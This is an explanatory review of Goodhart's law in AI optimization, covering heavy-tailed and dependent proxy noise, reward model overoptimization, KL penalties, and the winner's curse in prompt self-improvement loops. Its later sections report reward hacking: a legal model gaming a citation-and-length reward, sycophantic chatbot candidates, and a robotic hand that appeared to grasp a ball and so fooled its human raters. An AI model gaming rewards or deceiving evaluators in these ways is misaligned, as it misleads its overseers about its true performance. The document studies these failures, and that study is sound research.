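None of this refutes Grue_Slinky's argument as stated, because its second step assumes that a higher proxy means a higher goal on average. It does show that this assumption excludes the dangerous cases. With heavy-tailed noise, a proxy that works well for ordinary candidates can become useless for the highest-scoring ones, as Goodhart's law predicts. One could call this extremal Goodhart, because a line fitted to ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. The regressional label also fits, because the score is still the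 goal plus unrelated noise at every level. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model leaves this case out because it specifies normal noise.

### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection becomes useless for the goal, with a correlation near zero, and strong if it becomes harmful, with a negative correlation. For noise independent of the goal, their main results are:

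| Goal | Noise | Expected goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law, heavier tail than the noise | Power law | Keeps rising |

A power law is a distribution whose tail shrinks like a power of x, such as the 1/x² in the toy case. When the noise follows a power law, the correlation between score and goal can become negative among candidates that pass the threshold. If we know only that the noise is at least x, we should expect it to exceed x by an amount proportional to x. A candidate with a lower goal value needs more noise to pass, so if it does pass, it tends to land further above the threshold. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse candidates.

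Selecting on a proxy can backfire even when the selection is mild and the proxy is good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with noise of this kind and an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can backfire. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But in one of their examples, where goal and noise both follow power laws and the noise has the heavier tail, the harm appears only when selection is as strict as about one in four million.

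With normal noise the correlation also goes to zero, but extremely slowly. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.5, it is still about 0.26 among the top one in a million. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign", meaning that the correlation vanishes but the goal still rises towards its maximum.

They also change the other two definitions, calling Goodhart's law weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. A goal between 0 and 1 with independent power-law noise is thus a strong case by the 2024 definition and a weak one by the 2025 definition. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" in yet another sense, for goals with heavier tails than the noise. Because the labels vary, checking what happens to the expected goal is safer than relying on them.

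Majka and El-Mhamdi's main aim was to drop the assumption of independence. If goal and noise are jointly normal but correlated, the regression ratio becomes

(Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(noise) + 2 Cov)

where Cov is the covariance of goal and noise. With variances of 1 and 0.5, a covariance of 0.25 lowers the ratio from 0.67 to 0.63, and a covariance of −0.25 raises it to 0.75. The outcome remains benign as long as the goal varies more than the noise.

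Heavy tails make dependence far more serious. In the other example, the goal is never negative and large noise tends to come with a small goal. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its worst possible value. It falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail, because in this example a given amount of noise then comes with a smaller goal. So once goal and noise are related, the heaviness of the tail alone doesn't determine how far the expected goal falls. If the noise exceeds x with probability 1/x², doubling a high threshold divides the expected goal by about 4, but if the probability is 1/x⁴, doubling it divides the expected goal by about 16.

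### Why independence is the most doubtful assumption

Anyone can write a proxy as the goal plus noise, since the noise is defined as the difference between them. The real assumption is that the noise is unrelated to the goal. Kwa and colleagues write that this assumption "seems to be violated in practice", and El-Mhamdi and Hoang also doubt that it holds for deployed algorithms.

The independence assumption limits the damage. If the noise is independent of the goal, a candidate that does better on the goal is always at least as likely to pass a threshold as one that does worse. Selection can then be useless, or worse than milder selection, but on average it cannot leave us worse off than choosing at random. Without independence, it can. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the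 goal is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues take a standard normal goal and add normal noise with variance 4, but only to candidates whose goal lies between −1 and 1. If every candidate had the same noise, the expected goal would grow without limit as selection became stronger. Here, nearly all the very high scores go to the noisy candidates in the middle, because the best candidates have no noise to raise their scores. The expected goal tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the selected candidates come increasingly from the top of the noisy range. They are still right that the gain stops.

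There are good reasons to expect the noise to depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a proxy may have no extreme values even when the goal does. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, even the lowest rating is far above what a disastrous outcome deserves, so the noise has to be large and positive when the goal is very low.

Other people can also create dependence on purpose. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial models, an agent knows which proxy a regulator will use and narrows the options beforehand to those in which high noise goes with what the agent wants. The regulator then selects for a high proxy, and so for high noise, which serves the agent's goal.

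El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case without an adversary, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already consumed. The goal was the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. The proxy estimated this satisfaction but underestimated how easily tastes shift, because it gave the user's original taste as much weight as 50 items of content, when the true figure was 5. Across 100,000 randomly chosen settings of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal.

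Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence also explains why, in earlier experiments, optimizing hard for a reward model's score eventually made the outputs worse. Outputs that the reward model greatly overrates may tend to have features that people dislike.

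## What experiments on AI systems show

Kwa and colleagues were trying to explain earlier experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all at OpenAI, ran these experiments to find out how far a developer can push up a reward model's score before the outputs get worse.

Measuring this with people would have required a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and treated its score as the goal. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the answer with the higher gold score as better. They used these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

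They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n selection picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, as in the best-of-100 example. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To measure the amount of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model:

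KL = average of log(P/Q) over the optimized model's outputs

Here P is the probability that the optimized model gives an output, and Q is the probability that the starting model gives it. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the optimized model favours outputs that the starting model rarely produces. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For best-of-n selection, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for the best of 100 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

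As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's average score set to zero, two curves described the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for n up to 1,000. They then went up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, as a test of a prediction made in advance, and report that their curves predict accurately. (The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.)

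### Reading the two constants

Regressional Goodhart with normal noise would look different on such a plot. In the earlier example, with a goal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the winner's score is about 1.6 times d and its goal about 1.1 times d, whether n is 10, 100 or 1,000. Both lines are nearly straight, and the noise makes the goal's line less steep but never turns it downwards.

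Gao and colleagues therefore treat the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the fall, β, mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the reward model scores answers unlike those in its training data. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping.

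They reached their reading of β by elimination, and they allow that noise with a different distribution could also cause the fall. Their reading of α is less secure because it assumes that proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d, and they could not find a curve that predicted those scores well. They also say that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

The distinction has a practical consequence. Developers often collect fresh judgements on the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model in rounds. Suppose that there are k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Each round of reinforcement learning adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, so all k rounds together add

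d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus gains β × d × log k. The α term does not change, so by this analysis retraining reduces the extremal problem but not the regressional one. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation and expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

### How heavy the tails are

Developers also use KL divergence during reinforcement learning, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward to keep the model close to where it started. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping earlier would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings.

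Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. In the earlier toy case, noise exceeds x with probability 1/x², so it exceeds 1,000 in one answer in a million. If training makes such answers come up once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 2, because their noise averages 2,000. The KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. A model that used still rarer answers could get the same rise with even less divergence, and the goal need not improve at all.

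If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, the penalty works as intended. If the goal is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its expected value rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. The negative result shows only that bad models with little divergence exist. Training may not find one, but Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely to when a developer holds the divergence to a fixed target.

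One study tested whether reward model scores have heavy tails in practice. It used two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on chatbot text were both close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one test pointed to a possible heavy tail and another did not.

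Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of answers would take 13.4 nats of KL divergence, as much as picking the best of 1.7 million answers, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence against very heavy tails in these two models but weaker evidence about reward models in general, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

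Light tails do not explain the fall in the gold score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it comes from a dependence between error and goal, but they also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Many AI systems now improve themselves by trial and error. Such a system rewrites part of itself, such as its instructions, tests the new version on a small set of tasks, and keeps it if the score goes up. This resembles breeding more than picking the best of a hundred answers once, because each winner is the parent of the next candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the breeder's equation to this process.

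In Hu and Tang's main experiments, a small Qwen model starts with a one-sentence instruction for one of three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each generation of the loop, the model receives four of its failures and writes four new instructions. The loop scores them all on the same n test items and keeps the best if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang used 600 held-out items, which play no part in the selection, to measure how good the instructions really were.

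Within a generation, the real share of a candidate's measured lead over the average should on average equal the regression ratio, s² / (s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and e is that of the errors particular to each candidate. The candidates also share an error, because they all face the same items and the same rival. This shared error cancels in comparisons between candidates, but not in comparisons between the winner and the current instruction. With 16 items, the winner's true lead was 1 to 51 per cent of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The ratio predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.06 across all settings and set sizes. This prediction error fell to 0.03 when Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects, which included some disastrous rewrites.

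The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current instruction. When fewer rewrites really help, a larger share of the apparent improvements is due to noise. If a rewrite is really 5 points worse and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, it will still score higher than the current instruction 16 per cent of the time, by an average of 2.6 points.

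Hu and Tang show that if all rewrites are equally harmful and the loop draws fresh items each time, true performance drifts downwards while every accepted change looks like a gain. They call this regressional Goodhart, and here it lowers true performance even with normal noise. The earlier rule that the top scorer is the best choice assumed that all candidates share the same prior, but the current instruction and its rewrites have different priors because most of the rewrites are worse.

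The Bayesian remedy is to accept a rewritten instruction only if its measured gain exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent, the threshold is the average harm of a rewrite multiplied by e²/s², where e is the standard deviation of the measurement error and s is the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects. For rewrites that are 5 points worse on average, with s = 4 and e = 8, the threshold is 20 points. An error of 8 points is typical for 16 items. With 256 items, the error falls to 2 points and the threshold to 1.25.

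### What happened over whole runs

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses they had written down beforehand. With 16 items, the final instruction's score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using more items also produced better instructions on TREC, where the held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger. The held-out gain on GSM8K did not clearly change.

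The overstatement was also large with a newer model, and in GEPA, a widely used program that improves instructions by having a model reflect on failures. These are the gains in points with 16 selection items:

| Method and task | Measured gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Loop starting from a good instruction, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop starting from a good instruction, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
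| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

When GEPA scored candidates on 256 items, its measured and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points, but the held-out gains were no larger than with 16 items. Although scores on the 16-item set were misleading, the smaller set let GEPA try far more candidates for the same cost.

More careful acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. With 16 items, a Bayesian rule calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below the rule of keeping whatever scored better, with a standard error of 1.1. Choosing on half of the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2. A conventional significance test lost 7.4 points on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger, because it rejected so many real improvements.

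Hu and Tang suggest a reason, which they call lock-in. Loops normally reuse the same items, so the current instruction keeps the lucky score that got it accepted. A rewrite without the same luck has to be much better to replace it, so the loop already has a hidden threshold. Their data are consistent with lock-in but do not show that it is the cause. Lock-in might also explain why the predicted decline did not appear in the main study. On Banking77, where early runs had suggested a decline, loops with 16 items ended 0.6 points below their starting instruction, well within the margin of error, while their selection scores rose by 12.5 points.

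Scoring the first and the latest instruction on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the measured gain, and required only a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, an error that is still about as large as many of the gains.

### Gains that shrank, held up or reversed

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA and a similar program, SkillOpt, on mathematics problems with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both gained 6.0 points on the problems used for selection. SkillOpt had checked candidates 20 times on 50 problems, and a simulation of pure luck under those conditions gave a median gain of 6.2 points. Its gain shrank to 0.4 points on held-out problems. GEPA had compared only three candidates on 100 problems, and luck alone would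 produce a gain above 4.9 points just 5 per cent of the time. Its gain held up on held-out problems, where accuracy rose from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent.

In another test, Qwen3.8-27B answered general-knowledge questions, and SkillOpt accepted one edit out of 20. The selection score rose from 0.620 to 0.776, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points. Regression to the mean can produce this reversal if the average edit is harmful, because the selected edit's effect regresses towards that average, not towards zero.

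The overstatement is smaller in some settings. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned instructions for 11 models on the mathematics and law questions of a standard benchmark. The winning instructions scored on average 1 to 3 points above the reference figure. Part of that difference is not bias, because the reference averages over several good candidates.

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied a shrinkage correction to a mental-health chatbot with real users. Over eight cycles they compared new instructions with the current ones on randomly assigned users and promoted the version that most increased the share of users who came back the next day. Multiplying the winners' measured gains together gave a rise of 29.4 per cent. To correct it, they estimated from all 19 candidates that true effects averaged 1.0 per cent with a standard deviation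 of 1.9, while the measurement errors averaged 3.1. They then shrank each winner's gain towards 1.0 according to how noisy it was:

| Cycle | Measured gain | Standard error | Fraction of lead kept | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.0 | 0.12 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 2.4 | 0.37 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 6.5% | 3.1 | 0.27 | 2.5% |

The corrected total was 13.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.4 to 22.7. A simulation of the selection process gave 11.1 per cent. More than half of the apparent improvement was probably luck, but a worthwhile gain remained.

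This correction deals only with errors in measuring how many users return, so it can't show whether those users are better off. In the fourth cycle, one candidate had an acceptable retention result, but 13.8 per cent of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7 per cent for the current version. Zhu and colleagues excluded it only because they measured sycophancy separately.

### Errors that are not noise

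*Better Call Reward* describes a failure that was not caused by measurement noise. Two researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The same answer would always get the same score, so averaging repeated scores or shrinking them toward the mean would have changed nothing.

The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent. The true reward did not reflect this fall because it gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero.

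After training, the share of the model's responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 10.9 per cent. The model was rewarded for length up to about 308 words, but the researchers had capped responses at 256 tokens, which is fewer words than that. Its responses ran up to the cap, which cut off the answer that should have come at the end. The model was right on 66 per cent of the 35 or so questions it did answer, so it may not have lost much legal ability. It is unclear whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

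Held-out questions exposed the problem here because the researchers knew the right answers. Fresh data are much less useful when a model has to supply the missing outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this with an example that can be pictured as a drug. Suppose its benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99 per cent of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst fits a straight line to unlimited data from random doses. The line is typically off by only about 6, but its highest prediction is a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, so the analyst would recommend that dose even though its true benefit is zero. A second line, fitted to entirely separate data, would be identical and appear to confirm the prediction.

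Splitting the data removes the luck that helped an option win, but not an error that every model of the same kind will repeat. Bastani and colleagues also simulated placing refugees in 43 locations, under conditions where no assignment method could raise employment more than random assignment would. When they evaluated the chosen assignments with a predictive model, they still estimated gains of around 60 per cent, similar to the 22 to 75 per cent in published studies of real data. The published gains may still be genuine. After seeing the critique, one of the teams behind those studies produced new estimates from the actual outcomes of refugees whose placements matched the algorithm's choice.

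In the drug example, a single trial at the maximum dose would have exposed the error. More data from the old range of doses would hardly help, because few of those doses lie where the line is wrong. Similarly, the retraining that Gao and colleagues analyse is promising because it collects judgements on the optimized model's current outputs. But those judgements must be sound. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. More feedback from people fooled in the same way would have reinforced the same behaviour.
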